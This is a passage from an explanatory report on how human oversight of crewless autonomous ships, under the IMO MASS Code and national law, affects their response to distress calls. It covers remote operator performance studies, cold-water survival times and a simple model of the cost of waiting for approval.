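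Whether a person must take the rescue decision is open to interpretation. Some provisions suggest that a person must. The rescue chapter addresses the master, the navigation chapter requires the master's approval for a new voyage plan, and company procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority. Other provisions support letting software decide. The Code's definition of an autonomous process includes decision-making without human intervention, functions may be assigned to a "human or software" agent, and an annex lists search and rescue among the functions that may be autonomous or remotely operated. The better reading is that the master must be able to take every decision and is responsible for all of them, but need not take each one personally. This is close to supervision with override, except that the master must also approve a change of voyage plan.

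Under this reading, a decision not to help has the fewest safeguards, because sailing on doesn't change the voyage plan and so needs no approval. Software that classes a distress call as a false alarm and continues the voyage would trigger fewer of the Code's checks than software that diverts the ship to help.

### A rescue outside the operational envelope

The envelope should include the area where the ship may operate, the satellite coverage there, the weather the ship can handle and the limits for each mode of operation. Suppose the flag state has approved the container ship to sail autonomously within 25 nautical miles of its planned track, in waves of up to four metres, and no closer than one nautical mile to other vessels in open sea. The ship is heading east when the fishing boat, 40 nautical miles to the south, sends its alert. The master approves the diversion. After two hours and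 five minutes the ship reaches the edge of its approved area, still 15 nautical miles, or an hour and a quarter, from the fishing boat.

Under section 8.4, a ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. The designers probably had a failed engine or a lost satellite link in mind, so the fallback might be to stop or to turn back towards the planned track, either of which would be reasonable after a breakdown. Here, a fully working ship following its approved procedure would stop short of six people it could have reached.

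Under the Code, the fallback response should avoid harm to human life, and a fallback state should not increase the threat to human life. If this includes the lives of the fishermen, turning away from them is a poor fallback. But the drafters were most likely thinking of harm the ship itself might cause, and the software will do what its designers programmed, however a lawyer would read the Code.

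The master could override the fallback and keep going. SOLAS protects a master who does this to save life, and the Code calls for the means to do it. The ship would then be operating where nobody had approved it or perhaps tested it, and the Code uses the term "unsafe state" for a system that exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. A master might reasonably accept that risk with an empty ship and six people in danger. Without an override, the ship stops, which would happen if the master had gone to find a colleague or the link failed at the edge of satellite coverage.

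A better solution is to plan for the diversion before the voyage. The envelope should describe the ship's use cases, and answering a distress alert could be one of them, with a larger area and its own limits on waves and distance. The mode of operation could also change, from autonomous on the way to remotely operated near the casualty. The company would have to show in a risk assessment and in trials that the ship could manage this. That costs money, but otherwise the company would find out only during a rescue whether the ship could do it.

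The Code allows a ship to have several fallback states, and a distress response also needs its own. Stopping the engine and drifting is fairly safe in mid-ocean. But if the link fails when the ship is 100 metres upwind of a raft and drifting one knot faster than the raft, the hull will reach it in just over three minutes. The fallback there should be to move clear, hold a position at a safe distance and keep calling for help. The software needs the people's positions to do that, and the ship's sensors may no longer be detecting some of them.

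### What IMO put off and when the Code may become binding

Before MSC 111, a working group discussed how a master might delegate tasks and duties. According to IMO, the committee agreed that separate provisions were unnecessary "at this stage". The Code therefore leaves open whether a remote operator may decline a distress call on the master's behalf, or whether one master could give the same standing instruction to twenty ships. Companies will have to write their own rules, and a court may eventually have to decide whether the master could delegate the decision about a rescue.

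Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, or how people and automated systems share work and pass control between them. The committee decided it was more appropriate to consider this during an "experience-building phase", in which states use the voluntary Code and report what happens. Waiting for evidence before writing detailed rules makes some sense, but the Code already relies on people taking over from software in time, and the first ships will sail under it before IMO has agreed what makes a good handover.

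gCaptain describes the experience-building phase as beginning on 1 July 2026. In practice, MSC 111 ran out of time to discuss a framework for it, and states have no agreed form for reporting yet. MSC 112, due in December 2026, is expected to write the framework, decide what data to collect, and draw up detailed requests for the specialist sub-committees that will review the Code. One of these deals with navigation, communications and search and rescue, so it would be the natural place to repair chapter 21.

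According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. The voluntary period would then last five and a half years. Several delegations at MSC 111 called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and the road map allows the date to be revised.

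Even ten years might produce little evidence about rescues. Suppose 50 crewless cargo ships take part for four years and divert as often as Amver's ships did in 2025, about once a year for every 450 ships. The expected total is less than 0.5 diversions, and there is a 64% chance of none. If the reporting form covers only actual rescues, IMO could write the mandatory chapter knowing hardly more than it does now. The form should also cover drills, staged distress calls and every real alert a ship received, whether or not the ship acted on it, and how long a person took to answer.

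### Who decides under national law

Until 2032 at the earliest, the flag state decides most of what is required. It approves the ship's operational envelope and manning, agrees to any waiver of chapter 21, and can make the Code's recommendations binding in its own law. Existing national laws on rescue also apply, and they differ in whom they hold responsible.

In the United Kingdom, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as including every person, except a pilot, who has command or charge of a ship. The definition does not mention being on board, so it fits a master ashore, and the regulations that implement SOLAS give that person the duty to go to the rescue. The third edition of the UK's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels, but the code covers boats under 24 metres long, so it would not apply to the container ship.

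The United States has a wider rule. Section 2304 of title 46 of the US Code places the duty on the "master or individual in charge of a vessel", and anyone who fails in it can be fined up to $1,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. A remote operator who has the controls while the master is in another room could well be an individual in charge. The American wording helps if the two disagree or if nobody can find the master, because the operator would also have a duty. But it could also lead each to assume that the other will act.

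France changed its law in October 2021 to recognise autonomous ships, whether operated remotely or by their own systems, and with or without seafarers on board. The captain still has the duty to assist. The French answer to the Comité Maritime International's survey went further on equipment than the other two countries' law. If France made the ability to recover and shelter people a condition of registration, a French captain ashore would have more options in a rescue than one whose ship had only a radio.

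All three countries hold a person responsible for failing to help, but none of these provisions on assistance requires a person to make the decision at the time. A ship would satisfy them if it turned towards the fishing boat under a standing instruction while its master was still reading the alert. It is less clear how a court would rule if the software received the alert and wrongly dismissed it without notifying anyone. The duty in SOLAS begins when the master receives information that people are in distress, and this master would have received none. A flag state could make the duty apply in this case by treating an alert received by the ship as received by its master.

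Coastal states may add their own conditions. During the debate at MSC 111, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into waters under its jurisdiction. A country with a long coast and few rescue boats might admit crewless ships to its ports only if a named person answers distress calls within a set time. If several countries set different limits, a ship on a regular route between them would have to meet the shortest.

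## How well people supervise ships from shore

A coastal state can require a named person to answer distress calls within five minutes, but when a call comes, that person may have spent six hours watching three ships cross an empty ocean. The few experiments on remote supervision, hardly any of which have tested a rescue, suggest that people do better when they supervise one ship rather than three and when they have a minute to act rather than twenty seconds.

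### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is nominal if a document names someone as responsible for a decision, and effective if that person could have changed the outcome. Every ship that follows the MASS Code has at least nominal oversight, because it always has a human master. The uncrewed boat in the Lake Erie collision also had nominal oversight, from a pilot ashore who was monitoring it only passively.

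Oversight is effective only if the case reaches the operator, who must understand it in time to act differently and be willing to disagree with the software. It can be effective without changing the decision. An operator who looks at a clip and agrees that the shape is a plastic drum has overseen the decision effectively, but one who presses "agree" without looking has not, even if the shape really was a drum.

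The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well an operator supervises a ship. If the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 20 are wrong, an operator who accepts them all is right 98% of the time but adds nothing. A second operator who catches 15 of the 20 mistakes but also overturns 30 good suggestions ends up with 35 mistakes, which is worse than having no operator by this measure. But if the 15 mistakes were failures to spot people in the water, and the 30 wrong overrides only caused unnecessary half-hour turns, the second operator is far more useful. A test therefore has to include cases in which the software is wrong, and count the mistakes an operator catches separately from the good suggestions the operator overturns.

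### Attention and skill on a quiet watch

The operator has nothing to do for most of an ocean watch, and people find it hard to stay attentive for long when they have nothing to do. *Behind the eyes*, which describes a lookout experiment with 60 seafarers in a ship simulator, cites brain-imaging work that also suggests this.

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mostly around Nordic ferry services. Many of them saw mind-wandering as a risk of passive monitoring, because operators must stay ready to act through hours when nothing happens. False alarms probably make this worse. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of failing battery sensors. An operator who has silenced many false alarms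 may be slow to check the next one, even if a camera has detected a swimmer.

The most direct test of passive monitoring found a smaller effect on performance than these accounts suggest. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 gamers and navigators in charge of simulated ships. Each participant handled one incident in which the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and another in which they had to notice the problem and take over themselves. They had first monitored passively for either 5 or 30 minutes. The length of monitoring affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. However, half an hour is short for a watch, and people in an experiment expect something to happen, so the result is weak evidence about how people perform hours into a watch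 after many uneventful nights.

Practical skill fades over months. Porathe expects that operators of mature automation will seldom need to intervene, and will lose both their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a ship is moving and responding. They would practise rescue least. If crewless ships diverted to rescues as rarely as Amver's ships did in 2025, an operator who watched three ships for 1,750 hours a year would have about a 4% chance of handling even one diversion in a thirty-year career. A captain who spends half of each year at sea would have about a 3% chance, but captains regularly handle a ship and rehearse rescues with a crew.

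### Understanding the scene after an alert

When the alarm sounds, the operator has to rebuild situation awareness, which means noticing what is around the ship, working out what it means and judging what will happen next. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues note in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload* that losses of situation awareness are most often reported at the first step, perception. These losses also affect the later steps, because an operator who hasn't noticed a second life raft can't take it into account.

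The best figures on how long it takes to take control come from conventional ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. In an emergency, the masters needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. Routine calls took 6.1 minutes on average and up to 30. The masters were estimating from memory, and their times include the walk to the bridge. A master called from elsewhere in a shore control building would also have to walk, unlike an operator already at a console. For people already in the control room, the survey cites earlier studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more.

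More experienced masters did not report faster times. How they received the information seemed to matter more. Of the 37 masters who rated the handover in their most stressful call, 27 (73%) found the junior officer's briefing fully effective, but only 18 (49%) said the same of the bridge's alarms and automatic messages. A crewless ship has no junior officer, so its operator starts with the alarms and messages, which fewer masters found fully effective.

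### Agreeing with the software

People who work with a dependable system tend to accept its suggestions, including the wrong ones. This particularly weakens oversight that relies on a person approving the system's decisions. An operator who receives a clip labelled "debris, 94%" may expect debris and see it, even if the label is wrong. Experience also makes operators more likely to accept such a label, because few alarms are real.

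Mistrust also causes problems. Man and Persson met navigators who doubted that remote centres could work, because they had seen automated charging equipment and alarms fail. They also heard of incidents in which automation changed mode during a critical approach without sounding an alarm, so the crew could only react. In both cases people could not easily tell what the system was doing or why.

One remedy is to show operators how confident the software is, though the title of *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) suggests not relying on this alone. The study used a simple simulated collision-avoidance task, with a highly reliable but imperfect aid that gave a measure of confidence with some of its recommendations. A remote operations centre might do better to show the clip a few seconds before the software's label, so that operators form their own view first.

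### What cameras and screens leave out

On board, engineers notice faults from an odd sound or the smell of burning insulation, sometimes before any alarm. An officer on the bridge can feel the swell lift the hull and turn towards a shout. Ashore, they have only the sensor data that the connection transmits. Man and Persson saw a connection fail during a visit to one remote centre. Specialists in remote pilotage told them that a delay of more than about a second might be unacceptable in a time-critical manoeuvre.

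Adding screens does not necessarily help. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation, showing systems that worked in different ways. A master looking for a raft would have to know which screen to look at first.

### Two rescue exercises on a Stockholm ferry

The closest thing to a test of remote rescue is a set of three drills on the *MF Estelle*, a small automated ferry that crosses a canal in Stockholm. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios on Small MASS* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes the drills, which involved three mariners and used a life vest as the person in the water. In two drills, one operator on board did everything. In the third, a remote operator steered while a colleague on board handled the rescue equipment. The remote operator worked on the ferry's bridge with the windows covered, and had camera pictures, a chart with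 laser-scanner data and the thruster controls.

The remote operator struggled to find the vest on camera, and the laser scanner, which can pick up birds and canoeists, did not detect it. So the colleague on deck began calling out its position, for example "starboard side 120 degrees, distance 15 meters". The vest still drifted, and several approaches failed before they recovered it.

The drills with a single operator on board also went wrong. That operator had to steer from the bridge and then walk out on deck, by which time the vest had floated away. Once, the operator forgot to cut the power, so the automatic positioning system restarted the thrusters during the recovery and pushed the vest away. When a remote operator steered, the person on deck could stay at the rescue gate and prepare the equipment early. The remote operator therefore helped by working with someone on deck, but the container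 ship would have nobody on deck to call out the bearing.

In a later exercise with no crew aboard, described in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026), one remote operator acted as the ferry's master, while three firefighters played the rescue service and three researchers played the passengers. First, a dummy went overboard. The ferry held its position near the dummy, about 50 metres from the rescue area, while the fire brigade and its divers handled the recovery. Then a simulated fire broke out in the battery space, and finally the operator lost control of the ferry and had to anchor it remotely.

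The operator found the work much calmer than ordinary safety drills on board, and thought this helped him to think clearly. He also warned that it could feel like a video game if the cues were weak, which might make people slow to respond. At the busiest moments he was watching the ferry while dealing with the radio, the rescue organisations and the passengers, which he described as "too many external links". The container ship's master would have no passengers at first, but would have to deal with a rescue coordination centre, other ships and perhaps six frightened survivors.

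### One person and several ships

Remote operation saves the most money when each person supervises several ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports that no known published study has demonstrated that one operator can do this robustly in realistic conditions.

In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse when they had three vessels instead of one, when the critical period lasted 20 seconds instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. The experiment had five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, with an average of one participant per combination. It is therefore better evidence about each factor than about the worst case, in which an operator has three ships, 20 seconds and no decision support.

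Other tests are small. A student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, divided 13 people into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels. Each group had about four people, too few to settle whether the limit of six vessels assumed in the MUNIN project is safe. In Japan, Murai's *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which a captain watches replayed data from four vessels while sensors record eye movements and heart activity.

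Commercial experience with remote supervision is just beginning. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre supervised three vessels at once for the first time, including the *Yara Birkeland*. The trial tested a centre, so it does not establish how many vessels one person can supervise. One company told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six vessels.

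A particular risk is that an operator will apply what they know about one vessel to another, which researchers call the carryover effect. In a rescue, a master might tell the coordination centre that the ship has a crane when the crane is on a different ship. The centre might then stop looking for a vessel that can lift people.

| Study | People | Setting and task | Ships per person | Time | Result |
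|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | Simulated ships; take control in a critical event | 1 or 3 | 20 or 60 seconds allowed | Worse with three ships, less time or no decision support |
| Bram and colleagues | 3 mariners | Real ferry; recover a life vest | 1 | No takeover time given | Remote operator struggled to see the vest; several failed approaches |
| Costa and colleagues | 1 remote operator, 3 firefighters, 3 researchers | Real ferry; person overboard, fire, lost control | 1 | No takeover time given | Calmer operator, but too many channels at busy moments |
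| Wróbel and colleagues | 47 masters | Survey about conventional ships; called to the bridge | 1 | 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency, up to 10 | Human briefings rated above alarms |

### From collision avoidance to rescue

Most research on supervising ships concerns collision avoidance, where an encounter usually lasts minutes, has written rules and ends when the two ships are clear of each other. A rescue starts from an uncertain message, can last all night and requires the ship to approach something it would normally avoid.

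People probably need at least as long to understand a distress alert as a collision alarm, because a master has to learn the same things about the traffic and then find out how many people are in danger, what state they are in and who else is coming. Watching several ships at once should also make rescues harder to supervise, and the effect may be greater than in collision avoidance because a rescue occupies an operator for much longer. Findings about decision support for avoiding collisions apply less well to rescues. Software can derive a suggested turn from the collision regulations, but there is no similar rulebook for deciding whether an overcrowded boat will capsize if the ship comes closer.

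A distress alert resembles a handover, because the system alerts the operator that something is wrong. If the camera software classes a swimmer as foam, the operator has to notice the mistake unprompted, which is a takeover. A centre could pass every test that uses staged distress calls and still miss nearly all such swimmers.

The Stockholm exercises did involve rescue, but in much easier conditions than mid-ocean. They took place in good weather, and firefighters estimated that a boat could reach the ferry in about 15 minutes, or 45 if crews were busy. People on board could keep the casualty in sight, and a passenger threw a lifebuoy. The remote operators were on the ferry, not on shore. Bram and colleagues point out that their operator could feel the vessel move and the thrusters vibrate, so the drill probably made remote control look easier than it would be from land.

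It would be unwise to combine these studies into one failure rate. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats robust test methods and standardised assessment as a central basis for research in this field, and researchers are still developing both. Results from a canal exercise with seven participants cannot establish the failure rate for container ships in a gale.

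### What people ashore may do better

Supervision from shore should be compared with supervision from a crewed ship's bridge at two in the morning, when one officer may be on watch and the master asleep. The master then needs about three minutes to take charge, according to the survey, and may have slept badly for days in rough weather. An operator ashore can go home after a shift and is in no danger from the sea. Night shifts still tire people, but a shore centre can replace an exhausted operator more easily than a ship can replace its master.

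A shore centre can also call on specialists that cargo ships don't carry. In the three hours and twenty minutes the ship takes to reach the fishing boat, the master could bring in a doctor, an interpreter and an engineer who knows the crane. Thermal cameras and a drone can show things that an officer with binoculars would miss, if somebody is free to watch the images.

In a simulator study by Veitch and colleagues, neither gamers nor navigators outperformed the other group, so some of the skill of supervising a ship from a screen may not depend on years at sea. The finding concerns short interventions, so it doesn't show that a gamer could bring a 200-metre ship alongside a raft.

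These advantages matter most early in a rescue, when the operator is gathering information, talking to other people and deciding whether to divert. They matter less in the last hundred metres, when the operator needs to sense depth and motion and get an immediate response. A person ashore may therefore oversee the decision to divert effectively but oversee the approach only nominally.

### What improves supervision

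Of the possible improvements, giving operators more time has the clearest experimental support, because results were better with 60 seconds than with 20. Earlier warnings usually mean more false ones, because the software has less information. This trade-off hardly arises for a distress alert from 40 nautical miles away, because the system can call the operator as soon as the alert arrives instead of waiting until the ship needs help with the approach.

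Better displays also help. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The thesis that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that showing the system's reasoning affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and recommends showing it. The equivalent in a rescue might be to show why the software classified a shape as foam and which parts of the sea it has not searched.

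The remote operator in Stockholm wanted a view from above the ferry, with automatic tracking of people in the water. The tracking was essential to him, but if the chart already showed where the person was, the camera pictures were just useful. The pictures would matter more to a master who has to decide whether a shape is a person. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that went through seven rounds of design, with operator feedback and biometric measurements. Rescue staff could contribute to such design work.

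A second operator can help when there are too many channels for one person to follow. One could handle the ship while the other talks to the rescue coordination centre and watches for people in the water, much as the remote operator and the deckhand divided the work on the ferry. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet when a colleague is dealing with a critical event. Two ships in trouble at once would need a second backup, and participants thought the arrangement could be fragile as the number of ships grows.

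A quiet watch could also include tasks for the operator, such as checking each ship's position against the weather or choosing where it would turn if a distress call came. None of the experiments above tested this. The tasks would have to concern the ships, because an operator doing paperwork stays awake but learns nothing about conditions at sea.

Drills are the only regular practice most operators would get, and they also reveal faults in the plan. Bram and colleagues found that mariners had to depart from the written procedure to make it work. If they had attached the rescue sling as prescribed, it would have been nearly impossible to release from its pole. As a first step, Park, Johnsen and colleagues discussed crisis scenarios to look for weaknesses in how a remote centre for the same ferry would operate. Drills are still necessary, because a discussion would be unlikely to reveal problems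 such as the one in Stockholm, where the only telephone fell out of a chest pocket into the canal.

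## How oversight affects the speed of a rescue

Even a well-trained operator takes time to respond, and the ship keeps moving in the meantime. A delay of a few minutes may be trivial or fatal, depending on the ship's heading and how long the people in the water can survive.

### Where the time goes

A rescue has four stages: noticing the emergency, deciding what to do, sailing to the casualty and recovering the people. Human oversight mainly adds time to the decision. A rule that the master must approve a diversion does not delay the distress alert or slow the ship.

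Besides delaying the decision to help, human oversight can indirectly lengthen the journey and the recovery. If the ship is moving away from the people in danger while it waits for an answer, it has further to sail afterwards, and if an operator has to approve each movement of a crane, the recovery takes longer. Oversight can also save time, because a master who telephones the rescue coordination centre might learn of a more recent position for those people and avoid hours of searching.

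In the first of two cases, a ship making 14 knots passes someone in the water, and its camera detects them as it goes by. The ship sails on for three minutes until the master approves a turn, which is about the average time masters gave for taking charge in an emergency. By then it is about 1.3 kilometres past the person and has to cover the same distance back, so the three-minute wait delays the rescue by six minutes. At that range a head is smaller than one pixel on the camera described earlier, so the master cannot ask for a second look before deciding.

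In the second case, a distress alert comes from 60 nautical miles away. At 14 knots the ship needs about 257 minutes to get there, and waiting ten minutes for approval adds about 4%. This assumes the ship's planned route takes it neither towards the casualty nor away from it during the wait. The wait would add 20 minutes, or 8%, if the ship was sailing directly away, and no time if it was already heading straight there.

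The table shows both cases in one time budget. The times for noticing and recovering are invented, and so are the ten minutes a large ship would need to turn round and return to the swimmer without waiting.

| Part of the rescue | Ship passes a swimmer | Ship is called from 60 nautical miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Deciding | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Sailing | 13 minutes | 257 minutes |
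| Recovering | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Delay caused by approval | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The first delay may well do more harm than the second, even though it is shorter, because someone swimming without a life jacket has less time than people in a boat that is still afloat.

### How long people survive in the water

In cold water, people often drown long before their bodies cool enough to kill them. Sudden cold makes them gasp, and *The experience of drowning* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2021) reports that people in heavy normal clothing could hold their breath for an average of only 9.5 seconds when submerged in 5°C water. The muscles near the skin then cool and weaken. Even good swimmers may be unable to swim after as little as ten minutes in water below 15°C, compared with hours in warm water. Once they can no longer swim, the struggle to keep their mouths above the surface is unlikely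 to last much longer than 60 to 90 seconds.

For people who stay afloat, survival depends heavily on clothing and waves. The times below, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 CAT.IDE.H.295 Crew survival suits*, are estimates of the time within which the most vulnerable people who come down in cold northern seas are likely to drown.

| Clothing | Wind | Water at 5°C | Water at 13°C |
|---|---|---|---|
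| Working clothes | Calm to light breeze | 45 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Working clothes | Gentle to moderate breeze | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Working clothes | Fresh breeze or stronger | Significantly less than 30 minutes | Significantly less than 30 minutes |
| Leaking immersion suit | Gentle to moderate breeze | 2 hours 45 minutes | May well exceed 3 hours |
| Leaking immersion suit | Fresh breeze or stronger | Over an hour, perhaps, but significantly less than 2 hours 45 minutes | May well exceed 3 hours |

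Other methods give much longer survival times. In *Computational insights into survival durations and prehospital interventions in accidental cold-water immersion*, Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid (2024) simulated how the body loses heat and found an average survival time of 111 minutes in salt water at 5°C and 80 minutes at 0°C. The 5°C figure is well over twice the CAA's 45 minutes, but both could be roughly right, since the simulation gives an average for death from cooling and the CAA's figure is a limit for vulnerable people who drown.

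Rescue services use even longer survival times when they decide how long to search. IMO's *Guidance on the Use of the Graph at Figure N.14* (2013) explains that the survival graph in its search manual shows a "realistic upper limit" for people in normal clothing, based on the longest survival times in British and American incidents. This limit happens to be three times as long as it would take for half of people to die. The graph is therefore a sensible guide to when to stop searching, but it would be dangerous to use it to set how long an operator may take to answer. A company that read four hours off such a graph and concluded that a ten-minute delay hardly mattered would be basing its plans on the few people who survive longest.

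Transport Canada's *Survival in Cold Waters* (2003) describes people who died even though the survival curves put them in the safe range. Moderate cooling had left them unable to keep their backs to the waves, and they drowned in their life jackets. But according to a case study for the REF, the United Kingdom's assessment of university research, an analysis of fatal maritime incidents from 2007 to 2016 found that wearing a life jacket could have saved 180 people, or 47% of cases. If a camera can detect whether a swimmer has a life jacket, the software should include that in the alert so that the master knows how quickly to answer.

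*Cold water hazards and their effects*, part of an IMO guide, warns that swimmers can also lose their grip. If the ship has only a ladder, it must reach the swimmer while they can still climb. A delay of several minutes could leave the swimmer alive but impossible to rescue with the equipment on board.

Nobody can tell from a table exactly how long a particular person will survive in the water. In the International Maritime Rescue Federation's *Dr Paul Luckin discusses the medical realities of surviving in water*, Luckin lists body fat, hydration, wind, waves, the time of day and the person's state of mind among the factors that affect survival. IMO's graph stops at 20°C because individual circumstances matter even more in warmer water, and nobody can usefully set an upper limit on survival time. If their boat sank, the six people in the Indian Ocean would probably be in water warmer than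 20°C, so the container ship's master could not look up their survival time on the graph.

### When a better decision is worth the wait

Waiting for a person makes sense only if the person is likely enough to correct the software. A simple model shows how the delay trades off against the chance of a correction.

Suppose the right decision saves anyone still alive when the ship arrives, and the wrong one saves nobody. A person makes the right decision with probability p, and software alone makes it with probability q. The chance of being alive falls exponentially at a rate r, so after t minutes it is e^(−rt). If the ship arrives after T minutes without oversight, the chance of a successful rescue is q × e^(−rT). With oversight that delays the ship by d minutes, the chance is p × e^(−r(T + d)). The second is larger when

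d < ln(p/q) / r.

With invented accuracies of p = 0.95 for the person and q = 0.85 for the software, and a chance of survival that halves every 60 minutes, oversight saves more lives on average if it delays the ship by less than about 9.6 minutes. If the chance of survival halves every ten minutes, the limit is about 1.6 minutes. The table also varies the software's accuracy, keeping the person's at 0.95.

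| Chance of survival halves every | Software right 50% of the time | Software right 85% of the time | Software right 94% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 60 minutes | 56 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 55 seconds |
| 12 hours | 11 hours | 1 hour 56 minutes | 11 minutes |

Each minute spent waiting for the master's answer delays the rescue by two minutes because of the extra sailing, and the limit applies to the whole delay. The master has nearly five minutes to answer if the swimmer's chance of survival halves every 60 minutes, but only 48 seconds if it halves every ten minutes. A three-minute approval is therefore worth waiting for in the first case but not in the second.

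The result does not depend on T, so the 4% in the second case is misleading. A ten-minute delay removes the same share of survivors whether the voyage takes twenty minutes or four hours. If survival halves every 60 minutes, that share is 11%, and the ten-minute approval just fails the test. At that rate, however, only about 5% of people would still be alive when the ship arrived after 257 minutes. The CAA also warns that after about three hours a group in the water is likely to have scattered so widely that finding them is extremely difficult. A ship coming from 60 nautical miles away will therefore mostly find survivors who had a raft or a boat. Their survival might halve every 12 hours, in which case the master could take nearly two hours to decide without failing the test.

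One of the model's flaws is that survival does not fall at a steady rate. *The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection on the SAR Action* multiplies the chances that the search area contains the person, that searchers detect them and that they are still alive. It puts the chance that they are still alive at about 85% after one hour. At a steady rate, survival would halve every four and a quarter hours, but in the study it falls significantly later on. A swimmer in cold water without a life jacket may be fairly safe for the first ten minutes and dead two minutes later. Whether a two-minute delay matters therefore depends on when it happens.

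Another failure comes from counting correct dismissals of foam as right decisions, because they can hide missed swimmers, as they can when testing operators. So p and q must be the chances of a right decision when somebody is in the water. If the software turns the ship back for nearly every such person and the master sometimes mistakes one for foam, p is smaller than q, and waiting for the master does harm however quickly the master answers.

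The model also treats p as fixed, although the experiment with 20 and 60 seconds suggested that people decide better with more time. It assumes, too, that every request gets an answer. Suppose the ship sails on when nobody answers. With the same invented figures, requiring approval then saves fewer people than the software would alone once more than about one request in ten goes unanswered, even if every other answer is instant. A company that measures only how quickly its operators answer could easily miss this.

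### What the ship can do while a person decides

The model's least realistic assumption is that the ship does nothing useful while it waits. If the ship were allowed to start helping on its own, as in the earlier option, it would slow down, mark the position, relay the alert and, if safe, begin to turn back.

The master then decides while the ship is turning. If the ship needs ten minutes to return to the swimmer, the master causes a delay only by taking longer than that, so an answer after twelve minutes delays the rescue by two. In the second case, the ship could turn towards the distress alert at once. The master would have over four hours before anyone had to decide whether to go alongside, and could use the first ten minutes to check whether the diversion made sense. If it didn't, the ship would have lost at most about twenty minutes.

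Turning back early also helps the master decide well. In the first case, the view of the shape gets worse every second the ship sails on. Turning back brings the shape into range again, perhaps from an angle that shows an arm or a life jacket. The master can then order the ship to keep approaching until the view is clear, instead of guessing from one clip.

This works only if the software's message shows the master which decision is still open, as in "possible person in water, turning back, approval needed before approaching within 200 metres". If the message just reads "approve?", the master may think that the ship is waiting and rush the answer.

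### Whether these steps can be undone

The argument for letting software start a rescue is that a person can cancel what it has done, but some steps are easier to cancel than others.

Marking the swimmer's position is harmless because it only stores a point on a chart, but the mark has to move with the water. In a one-knot current, a swimmer would drift about 300 metres from a fixed point in ten minutes. The ship could also drop a lit buoy, which would drift in roughly the same direction as the swimmer. The ship could not get the buoy back, but the swimmer might reach it and hold on.

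Slowing down usually delays the ship by a few minutes, and the ship can speed up again. Slowing down is riskier when another vessel is close behind, or in high waves, where a slow ship steers badly. In waters with piracy, it also makes the ship easier to board.

Turning back is harder to undo. The ship could collide with another vessel in a busy lane, or roll enough to lose containers if the turn puts the waves on its side. "If safe" therefore has to mean a tested rule about traffic, depth, speed and waves. The ship could also run over the swimmer, so it should aim to one side of the mark.

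When a ship relays an alert, the rescue coordination centre may send a helicopter in response. Even with the second camera check described earlier, each ship would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If fifty ships relayed every one, rescue coordination centres would receive about 915 false reports a year, more than the 741 distress calls Inmarsat counted in 2025. A ship should probably send its own camera alarms to its operations centre first, and relay them to the rescue coordination centre only if a person confirms them or nobody answers. An alert from a radio or beacon is different, because a person chose to send it or a device sent it automatically, and the rescue coordination centre will want to know at once who heard it.

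Other people's reliance on the ship is the hardest thing to undo. If the centre sees the container ship turn south, it may release a second vessel that could have recovered the people an hour sooner. If the master then cancels the diversion, the second vessel has to turn back. The ship's first message should make clear that no person has yet confirmed the diversion, and the centre should keep the second vessel on its way until someone does.

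Survivors who see a ship turn towards them may fire their last flare or leave a floating crate to swim to it. Luckin describes a sudden drop in adrenaline when rescue seems imminent, which can contribute to dangerously low blood pressure. It is uncertain how often this would harm someone whose rescuer turned away again, but a ship that has come close enough for survivors to see it should not leave just because a video clip looked doubtful on a small screen.

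Most of these harms are still smaller than the harm of leaving a person behind. The steps are easy to undo in open water, when no other vessel has changed its plans and the survivors can't see the ship. They become much harder to undo as the ship gets nearer, and ideally the person ashore will have answered before then.

### When the satellite link fails

A master ashore cannot make decisions for a ship that has lost contact with the operations centre. The best recent measurements suggest that short interruptions to the connection are common, but that the normal signal delay is too small to matter for most decisions.

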